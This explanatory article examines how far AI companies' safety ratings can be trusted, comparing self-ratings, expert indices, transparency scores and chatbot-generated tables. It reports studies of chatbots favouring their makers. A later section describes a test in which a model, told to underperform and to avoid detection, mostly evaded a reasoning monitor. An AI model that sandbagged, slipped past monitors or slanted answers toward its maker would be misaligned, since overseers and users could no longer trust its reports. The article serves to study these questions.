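# How Reliable Are AI Companies' Ratings of Their Own Safety and Research Priorities?

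## What a safety rating is, and what its words can mean

A safety rating of an AI company is a judgement, expressed as a word, letter or number, of how well the company guards against harm from the systems it builds. Companies rate themselves. Research institutes and journalists also rate them, as do chatbots when users ask them to compare companies. Few people can examine an advanced AI system, so a legislator drafting a law or a hospital choosing a supplier mostly has to rely on someone else's judgement.

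The companies that come up repeatedly are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (the Llama models) and xAI (Grok), which Elon Musk founded. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of experts awards letter grades, covers nine companies: these five, Mistral of France, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

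Most of what a rater knows about these companies comes from the companies. When they release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many also have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* compares three of these: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Companies also publish research papers, but they choose which ones. Some raters also send companies questionnaires. The AI Safety Index uses one to fill gaps in the public record, such as how a company protects whistleblowers. All of this is disclosure, meaning information that a company chooses or is required to make public.

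### Who is doing the rating

Ratings differ first in who makes them. A self-rating is the company's own judgement, such as OpenAI's declaration that it "sufficiently minimized" certain risks. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of such declarations, found that OpenAI had supported this one with nothing substantive about security, not even which kinds of intruder it believed it could keep out. A company knows more about its systems than any outsider, so its self-rating could be the best informed, but it is also the hardest to check.

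Outsiders can grade a company from its disclosures. The AI Safety Index largely works this way, as does Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which awards points for how much a company reveals. Such a grade describes the company more than its products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the AI Safety Index's scores are "not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production".

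That requires someone to test the models by giving them questions or tasks and scoring the responses. The company's written statements don't affect the result, but the result covers only what the tester thought to try. Testing and disclosure-based grading overlap a little, since the panel behind the AI Safety Index also looks at benchmark results, which are scores on standard tests.

Some ratings appear in comparison tables with no stated method. A website lists companies along one side and virtues along the other, and puts a word in each box. The reader can't tell whether that word is based on a self-rating, an expert grade, a test or nothing at all.

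### Agreement is not accuracy

The worth of any rating depends on its reliability and its validity. A rating is reliable to the degree that another rater, or the same rater later, would reach the same result from the same facts. It is valid to the degree that it measures what it is named after.

Suppose a rater scores safety by counting the pages of each company's latest system card. The score would be almost perfectly reliable, because anyone who repeated the count would get the same number. But it would have almost no validity as a measure of safety, because a company could double its score by adding appendices without changing its models. Low reliability is easier to notice. If two raters look at the same facts and one gives an A and the other a D, at least one of those grades is a poor measure of the company. Disagreement between raters is therefore a warning, but agreement on its own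 proves little, because the raters may all be using the same poor measure.

### Reading one row

Many tables contain rows like "Safety: high. Interpretability: high. Openness: low." Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Openness is how much of a model others may obtain, use and change, especially its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Each rating could describe what the company has said, what it does, or what results.

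| Cell | As a statement | As a practice | As an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: high | The company has published a safety framework | It tests each model before release and acts on what it finds | Its models seldom cause harm or help anyone to cause it |
| Interpretability: high | The company names the field as a priority | Its researchers study the insides of models and publish papers | Its staff can explain why a model gave a particular answer |
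| Openness: low | The company says it will keep its weights private | It offers the model only through its own service | Outsiders cannot run, inspect or alter the model for themselves |

The three readings are nearly the same in the openness row, because anyone can check whether the weights can be downloaded. They differ in the other two rows, where a company can publish a good framework and ignore it, or publish many papers on interpretability and still not know why its model did something. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel thought the gap between statement and practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI was wide enough to call stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

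A "high" safety rating can mean high relative to other companies or high on an absolute scale. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the summer 2026 edition of the index, but its score was 2.66 out of 4, a C+, which is middling by the panel's own absolute standard. Someone summarizing the results in a table could defend rating Anthropic either "high" or "medium".

A higher rating can mean greater risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, uses "High" and "Critical" for levels of dangerous capability, so someone skimming OpenAI's system cards for safety ratings could easily mistake "High" for a good one.

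The date of a safety rating matters more than most tables make clear, because both rankings and company policies change. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits, so a table entry based on the older policies overstates what all four now promise.

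The test of a rating's evidence is whether a stranger could find the document or experiment the rating is based on. If that evidence is a published policy, the rating can support a claim about what the company says but not about outcomes, however confidently it is worded.

### Why "high" and "low" do not average

Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which puts ratings in order but doesn't define the distances between them. Unless someone defines how the step from low to medium compares in size with the step from medium to high, an average of these ratings has no settled meaning.

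The numbers assigned to the words can decide which company ranks higher, even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose Company A has the row above (high, high, low) and Company B has medium in all three columns. If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3, A averages 2.33 and B averages 2, so A ranks higher. Coding them as 1, 4 and 5 keeps the same order but puts low much further below medium. A then averages 3.67 and B averages 4, so B ranks higher.

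Adding up ratings across columns is also a problem, because "high" in safety and "high" in openness measure different things, and some people hold that releasing the weights of a powerful model makes it less safe. Letter grades have a milder version of this problem. The AI Safety Index converts A to F into 4 to 0 and averages its experts' grades, which treats the step from F to D as equal to the step from B to A.

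### Following two tables back to their sources

Neural Intelligence's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Google* is an undated web page with a table of safety approaches. For transparency, OpenAI gets "Medium", Anthropic "High" and Google "Medium". For resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules), OpenAI gets "Good", Anthropic "Best" and Google "Good".

The jailbreak row mixes two scales, because "Good" is a level and "Best" is a rank. The best of three defences can still be weak. The ratings for outside research, "Limited", "Encouraged" and "Partnership", do not form an order. The page gives no method and cites no jailbreak test or transparency index to support any of these words. Further down, it recommends Claude to businesses that care about safety, giving as its reason a "Safety reputation" that tables like this one help to create.

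The transparency row, at least, can be checked against outside rankings, but which company ranks higher depends on the year. Among the six companies that Stanford CRFM scored in both 2023 and 2025, OpenAI fell from second to sixth and Anthropic rose from fifth to second. The table compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, so it falls between the two editions.

Some table entries can be traced to a source. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, includes a table of which safety policies contain which elements. It lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Meta and xAI, whose policies contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anyone who doubts the entry for Meta can check Meta's policy. The entry shows only that the policy contains thresholds,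 not that the company will honour them.

Chatbots now produce many comparisons of this kind. At least one public wiki about the future of AI consists entirely of chatbot-written pages, and its maker warns readers that a grade without a citation may well be the chatbot's guess. Most comparisons don't show their raw material, but one published by the website Hard Prompts does. The site had eight chatbots rank the big AI developers by their commitment to safety, and it reports that all 32 answers ranked Anthropic first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third.

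The same page shows that the chatbots did not all agree. According to the page, GPT-5 ranked Microsoft third, above OpenAI, and one of the printed answers ranks OpenAI above Google DeepMind. Several chatbots described their answers as snapshots of 2024 or early 2025, although three of the eight came out in November 2025. One answer attributes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to Anthropic.

Anthropic's first place looks stable across the chatbots' answers. But the reasons they gave for it were mostly the company's founding purpose, legal form and published research, which are statements or practices, and they cited hardly any outcomes. The eight chatbots' answers also aren't independent, because the chatbots learned from much the same public writing, so relying on their agreement has the same problem as counting pages.

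### Do chatbots favour the company that made them?

Several teams have tested this, and the answer is that some do, on some tasks.

The crudest test uses word association. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave chatbots a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. In ChatGPT's public interface, GPT-4o's pairings favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gemini and Claude models also favoured their own names. GPT-4o's preference vanished when it was tested through the API, the connection that programmers use, probably because nothing there told the model what it was. One line of instruction giving its true name restored the preference, and a line telling it that it was Gemini almost completely reversed the preference. The same model can therefore give different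 ratings depending on whether the surrounding software has told it its name.

Pairing "GPT" with "wonderful" is very different from rating a company, though. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, came closer by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products and comparing the rankings with benchmark results. Models from all three providers ranked their own company's products higher than the results justified, and OpenAI's models did so most. The average gain was 0.2 places, or about one place in every five rankings.

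Safety tables also depend on how a chatbot handles bad news about its maker. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They registered their method in advance, which guards against picking a flattering analysis afterwards. Other language models then marked how favourable each answer was. Some models are kind to everybody and some stories are mild, so Finke and Casper treated each mark as a sum of separate effects:

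mark = average + model + story + marker + wording of the question + θ × own + chance

Here "own" is ½ when the story concerns the model's maker and −½ when it does not, so θ is the extra favour a company's models show towards that company after accounting for the other effects. It could run from −1 to 1. The estimate was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. For Alibaba, Meta and Google it was indistinguishable from zero. At all four companies with an effect, the newest model tested showed the smallest one. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. The marks were averages of scores from 1 to 5, so the caution about ordinal scales applies here too, and the exact sizes are less reliable than the finding that a gap exists.

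*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same favouritism when users had not asked about the model's maker. In one test, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such shift, and Gemini's answers were slightly less favourable to Google. A critic replying to the paper's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected that the test relied on three phrasings of the question and that Gemini also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic. If Gemini did, part of what looks like loyalty in Claude may be an opinion of Anthropic that other companies' models share. The objection has some force against this test, but less against another in the paper, which asked for research papers relevant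 to a job offer. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of one Claude model's answers cited a study that favours moving, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

The software around a model can matter more than the model. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which coding agents, programs that write and run code for a user, had to appoint an AI model as judge for tasks that included AI safety review. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.6 appointed a Claude model 92% of the time even when the instructions recommended a competitor. Through the API, it did so 7% of the time. But when agents graded code samples labelled with different authors' names, the experimenters found no meaningful bias towards the agents' own company.

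How much a chatbot favored its maker varied from test to test, so these results can't sort chatbots into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones. OpenAI's models favored OpenAI most in the product rankings, least among the four companies whose models showed bias in the news test, and not at all in the question about the bubble. Google's models promoted its products but did not soften negative news about the company. None of these studies had a chatbot fill in a safety table, and in the Hard Prompts comparison the GPT, Gemini and Grok models all put a competitor first, which self-preference cannot explain.

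Finke and Casper suggest that researchers and journalists use systems from more than one company, or none, for politically charged work. Hiding models' names also helps. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents picked the best of several answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. The agents tended to favour answers labelled with the names of more capable models and, in most of the tests, those labelled with the names of their own company's models. When instructed to load only the questions and answers, the agents no longer showed these preferences. A rater could likewise remove company names from documents before giving them to a chatbot, although a system card that describes its model in detail for a hundred pages is hard to disguise.

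## How AI companies rate themselves

AI companies rate themselves mainly by assigning risk levels to their own models and by answering questionnaires about their own practices.

### Three schemes for rating risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each rate their models under a safety framework they wrote themselves, but they don't all rate the same thing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models by what they can do in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High in an area if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and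 a Critical model needs them while it is still in development. Safeguards don't change a model's rating.

Anthropic now takes safeguards into account when it rates risk. Its policy used to centre on AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of protections that became stricter as a model's capabilities grew. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels are now in an appendix and the main instrument is a Risk Report. In the first report, Anthropic judged how much catastrophic risk its systems posed in several categories, given their capabilities and its protective measures. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, one problem with the old scheme was that the company found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

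Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the company's "critical capability levels" and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". In the company's view, a model can therefore reach a level without posing such a risk.

These differences make the labels hard to compare. An OpenAI model rated High and an Anthropic model rated low-risk could be equally capable and equally well guarded. Even within OpenAI, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework.

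Company insiders make most of the decisions. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

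### From test scores to a declared level

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good case to follow because the company published many of the scores behind the model's rating. The Preparedness Framework defines the levels in words but, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, does not detail the tests. OpenAI chooses the tests and reports them for each model. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cybersecurity and below High for self-improvement.

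OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. The company treats skill at fixing failed laboratory work as a sign of this ability, and ran four tests of that skill. For three, it set the threshold at roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reached. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge (things scientists learn mainly by doing), it based the threshold on the experts' most common answers.

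| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses to answer some dangerous questions that it may well be able to answer. In the last column, OpenAI counts those refusals as correct, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability. On the tacit knowledge test, this adjustment raises Astra's score from the equivalent of 38 right answers out of 60, well below the threshold, to 54, which is above it. Astra is above the threshold on three tests with the adjustment and on two without it.

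OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High. It gave no rule for how many tests a model must pass to reach that level, and it said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests Astra passed, because models may now score too well on them for the results to be informative.

Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. Three of these tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, a process it acknowledged was difficult. Astra fell far short on most of the tests. For example, the best score on a task about which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The closest result was on a test of predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, where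 Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600 but high enough to have crossed a threshold of 0.5.

The cybersecurity rating depended more on how the criteria were interpreted. A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened means well protected) and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

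OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It broke the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got a less clear-cut result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A High rating would have been reasonable based on Irregular's results alone, but OpenAI also had its own experts' results and chose the higher level.

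OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One of the tests used 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI said was below its threshold for High. OpenAI's discussion of the result doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't check the arithmetic as they can for the virology result.

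OpenAI also had to rate its safeguards. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and let other work continue. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI announced both judgements together, it never publicly rated Astra Critical without also rating its safeguards adequate.

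The evidence for those safeguards included tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided, using an internal report that the public has seen only in summary.

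According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does this work, but OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, so the levels may change, and a later model with the same rating may have faced a different test.

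### Answers to questionnaires

With a questionnaire, every company at least answers the same questions. The G7 countries have a voluntary one under their Hiroshima AI Process, in which companies report how they manage risk and govern themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that does economic and policy research, collects the reports and published a comparison of them in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute calls it one of the first comparative views of these practices. But the comparison is based on the companies' own descriptions, and a well-written description can make an ordinary practice look good. One indicator in the institute's own index rewards companies for submitting a report.

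The institute's survey for its summer 2026 index is easier to examine because the institute published the answers. It sent the survey to nine companies on 20 April 2026. The institute's description of its methods gives the total as 35 questions, but the form gives it as 34, and the form's sections add up to that number: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on companies' internal use of their models, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most questions are multiple choice, and companies could skip any question.

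Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had not skipped it before. The survey therefore has no answers from the four companies with the lowest overall scores in the index. Answering the survey is itself one of the index's 37 indicators, but it counts for too little to fully explain why these four score lowest.

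Even the five companies' answers are patchy. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, saying nothing had changed since the previous year. The form lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The survey asked whether each company had released exactly the version of its model that went through the final safety tests. OpenAI's column has the same answer as Google DeepMind's, about Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's framework, so OpenAI's own answer is missing.

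Google DeepMind's answer also shows why the comments matter, because its comment partly contradicts the option it ticked. That option was for companies that had changed the model after testing but had described all the changes in their documentation. In its comment, Google DeepMind added that the changes were very minor and that the summary in the model card for 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them. It defended the omission by saying that it gives more detail in its full safety reports, such as the one for the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considered its last "new" flagship.

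The answers on outside testing have a similar problem. The survey asked whether companies had commissioned independent organisations, with no financial or governance ties to them, to test the model for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said yes, and Z.ai said no.

A follow-up question was about the testers' independence. OpenAI had listed many testers but described only three as having no financial ties to it: the American and British governments' AI institutes, and METR. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it was short of capacity and had a longer project with OpenAI under way. By the survey's strict definition, OpenAI's "yes" for that model therefore depends on the two government institutes. Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers but never makes payment depend on their conclusions. Anthropic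 and Meta left the question blank.

Companies also keep some control over what the public learns from these tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they have the final say over what their own model documents report about outside results. OpenAI lets some testers publish separately, but must approve anything from the period before release. Anthropic said testers may publish after it reviews their work and possibly removes parts. A table that marked all four companies "yes" for external testing would not show these differences.

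### Why the panel disagreed with the companies

The survey also asked companies how fully they had implemented their safety frameworks. "Fully implemented" meant that every policy, process and technical safeguard in the framework was working, and "substantially implemented" meant that most were. The institute's expert panel graded the frameworks separately, so readers can compare the companies' answers with the panel's grades.

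| Company | Its own answer | Panel's grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | C |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | B- |
| Meta | Substantially implemented | C- |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress | C+ |
| Z.ai | No framework published | D- |

Z.ai has no published framework and, as expected, comes last on both measures. The other four companies form six pairs, but Anthropic and Meta gave the same answer, so only five pairs can be compared. The panel ranked two of those pairs in the same order as the companies' answers and three in the opposite order. Google DeepMind claimed the most progress but got a lower grade than Anthropic and OpenAI.

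The main reason is that implementing a framework fully doesn't make it a good one. The panel assessed the frameworks' content, such as how a company identifies risks and who has the authority to act on them. Its reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for unclear decision-making authority and for having no internal or external audit. If a framework doesn't include an audit, implementing it fully won't add one, so Google DeepMind's answer and the panel's C could both be right.

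Each company also chooses its own commitments, so one that makes fewer and easier promises can finish first. Google DeepMind also qualified its answer, saying that it had implemented everything required by the policy "and the risks we have detected". On that reading, a safeguard for a danger the company has not yet found doesn't count as missing. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially" and were asked on the form to name what was unfinished and when they expected to finish it, but neither did.

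Candour can also lower a company's self-rating. OpenAI's framework left the safeguards for Critical models to be worked out later, so "in progress" was a fair description, though a less strict company might have ticked "substantially". OpenAI admitted that outside testers finished their work only after many of its staff were already using the model, and that it had no written policy on telling the authorities about a model too dangerous to release. The index recommends that OpenAI change both practices, while companies that left such questions blank gave the institute less to criticise.

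It is also possible that OpenAI was simply further behind. The survey can't settle this, because the institute couldn't check the answers and had to assume they were true. Z.ai, for example, ticked all five emergency measures on the form, including a drill in the past year and a round-the-clock duty roster. The institute credits it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but the survey couldn't reveal whether Z.ai had overstated its preparations.

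The gap was wider on plans for future AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai all said in the survey that they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) safe and under control. The panel gave OpenAI and Anthropic a D+ and the other two an F for existential safety, the part of the index that covers such plans. The panel was judging how good the plans were, which the survey question didn't cover.

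### Do companies know themselves best?

There is still a serious argument for trusting companies' self-ratings. It depends on three premises: companies have evidence that outsiders lack, whoever has the most evidence is best placed to judge, and companies report what they really think. If all three are true, a company's rating of itself should be more reliable than anyone else's.

Companies have more evidence than outsiders. They can study a model for months before release, including versions trained not to refuse dangerous requests, and they know about failures that never became public. But this access does not guarantee that they understand the model. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11%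 of the deliberate errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them.

Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result is not evidence that it cheats on its own. Still, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to hide its abilities, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably. In another test, the task was to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. Some early versions of Astra inferred from a label in the test's software that there was only one right answer. OpenAI discovered this by reading records of the models' work, so inside access helped, but only after the test had produced scores.

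A company often has the best evidence of what it does, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good judge of itself. A rating also needs a standard, and someone who applies the same standard to every company. Anthropic can't tell from its own records whether what it calls "substantially implemented" is more or less than what Meta means by the same phrase.

Honesty is harder to assess, because companies benefit from good ratings. Some laws punish false statements, and companies sometimes publish unwelcome facts. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and rated it Critical even though that meant stronger safeguards and delays. Admissions like these deserve more trust than self-praise, since a company has less reason to invent them. But they don't show that the company's other answers are equally honest.

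Readers may learn very little from even an honest and well-informed rating. OpenAI keeps its full report on Astra's safeguards private, partly because it contains details that could help attackers, and Anthropic's first Risk Report has a redacted appendix. The secrecy may be justified, but it leaves readers with the company's conclusion and only part of the knowledge behind it. Individual test results are more useful. An outside biologist can look at Astra's score of 45.4% on published lab procedures and argue that the threshold should have been 40% instead of 54%, but has much less to evaluate when the company says only that its safeguards are sufficient.

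## Openness and transparency are different things

A company can let anyone download its model and still disclose very little about how it built the model or what people use it for. Another can publish detailed documentation without releasing its model. Comparison tables often combine availability and disclosure under one heading, so a high rating for "openness" might refer to either.

Anyone can download a model with open weights, run it on their own computers and adapt it, but the weights don't show what data the model was trained on or how its developer tested it.

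Open source is a stronger claim. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) summarises that definition as allowing people to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, change it and share it. People need more than a system's weights to study it properly. A thread on the Initiative's forum, *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, quotes a requirement that developers release the complete source code for training and running the system.

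Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. This includes information that people can't get by downloading the model, such as how many people use it, who tested it before release, and what the company does about customers who misuse it.

### Open but secretive

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies' transparency from 0 to 100. (Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on one flagship model each. The mean score was 41.

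| | Scored above 60 | Scored below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66 | DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 |
| Closed weights | Writer 72 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

Two of these four boxes contain companies that are open or transparent but not both. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, keeps its flagship model's weights private but came second on transparency. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best-known developers of open models but scored below the mean.

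DeepSeek got three of the four points for describing its model, but none for disclosing who uses it, what they use it for or how the company monitors it after release. OpenAI got no points for describing its o3 model, but three out of five for disclosing risks and four out of five for disclosing safeguards. Alibaba got none of the ten points for risks and safeguards. Readers can therefore learn more about a model's dangers from OpenAI's documents than from Alibaba's. But anyone can download Alibaba's model and test it, while people studying OpenAI's model depend on what the company reports and on whatever tests its service allows.

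The companies with open weights scored 50 on average, compared with 35 for the others. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness goes with transparency but doesn't guarantee it. However, the evidence that the two go together rests on very few companies. IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open group's average, and its median score is 32, below the closed group's 37.

### How a company gets its score

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

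In spring 2025, the researchers asked 23 companies each to write a report addressing all 100 indicators. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public documents.

An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude helped with the search. For the average company, it found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. The researchers reviewed everything it retrieved, because some of it only looked relevant.

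Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The scoring looks reliable, although the agreement rate slightly overstates how reliable it is, because two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would agree more than half the time.

The search is probably less reliable. Both scorers worked from the same report, so if the search missed a document, they could agree on a zero that the company didn't deserve. The agent found extra material, which suggests that searching by hand misses things fairly often.

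Companies could correct such mistakes after receiving their draft scores. Each had a week to respond, though many discussions went on longer. The companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Anthropic and DeepSeek took part in this stage even though they had not written reports.

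### What earns a point

The researchers publish every answer with its score, so readers can check which answers earned IBM its 95. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* includes information that hardly any other company provides. IBM estimated that training one of its Granite models took 757 megawatt-hours of electricity and that building it cost $10 million. Writer was the only other company to disclose its model's cost.

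IBM earned five other points just by stating that it had acquired no new human-made data for the model and did not train on its customers' prompts. One was for the pay and protection of data workers and another for the instructions it gave them, although by its account there were no such workers. Awarding these points is defensible because "none" is an informative answer, but a company that used no data workers and forgot to say so would not get them.

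A few of IBM's points are for indicators that require less than their names suggest. The indicator for outside access to training data requires access for only one financially independent organisation, and IBM named Schellman, a firm that audited it for a certificate. The public can't get all of the data. IBM also got the point for releasing training code, under a rule that the code "does not need to match the code used internally". The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter.

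Stanford HAI's article overstates the case when it credits IBM with giving enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. IBM itself says that some datasets it curated are not public, and the indicator requires nothing for data that a company developed internally.

By contrast, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek zero on all of the first ten indicators, which cover where the data came from and who produced it. DeepSeek had disclosed that it trained its base model on web pages and e-books, but not whether it collected them itself or used existing datasets, so it missed even the point for naming its methods of obtaining data. It could have clarified this when it discussed its draft scores, but its scores on these indicators stayed at zero.

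Companies earn these points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. A company can earn one by disclosing that it gives outside researchers no free access to its model. And only ten of the 100 indicators fall under the headings of risks and model safeguards, so a high total is weak evidence of safety. The Stanford centre behind the index discloses partnerships with IBM and Google and says they had no effect on the scores.

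### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The mean score fell 17 points from 2024 to 2025. A calculation from the published scores shows that most of the drop came from a change in which companies the index covered.

| Companies | 2024 mean | 2025 mean |
|---|---|---|
| All those in that year's edition | 58 | 41 |
| The nine in both editions | About 55 | 49 |
| Those in only one of the two editions | Over 60 | 21.5 |

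Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025, and all four scored below the mean. Most of the five companies that dropped out after 2024 had done well. If the index had covered only the nine companies in both editions, the mean would have fallen by 5 or 6 points.

Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and only 9 were the same. Some became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier to meet, because companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and can sometimes get a point by explaining that a contract forbids them to answer.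 The totals can't show how far these changes cancelled out.

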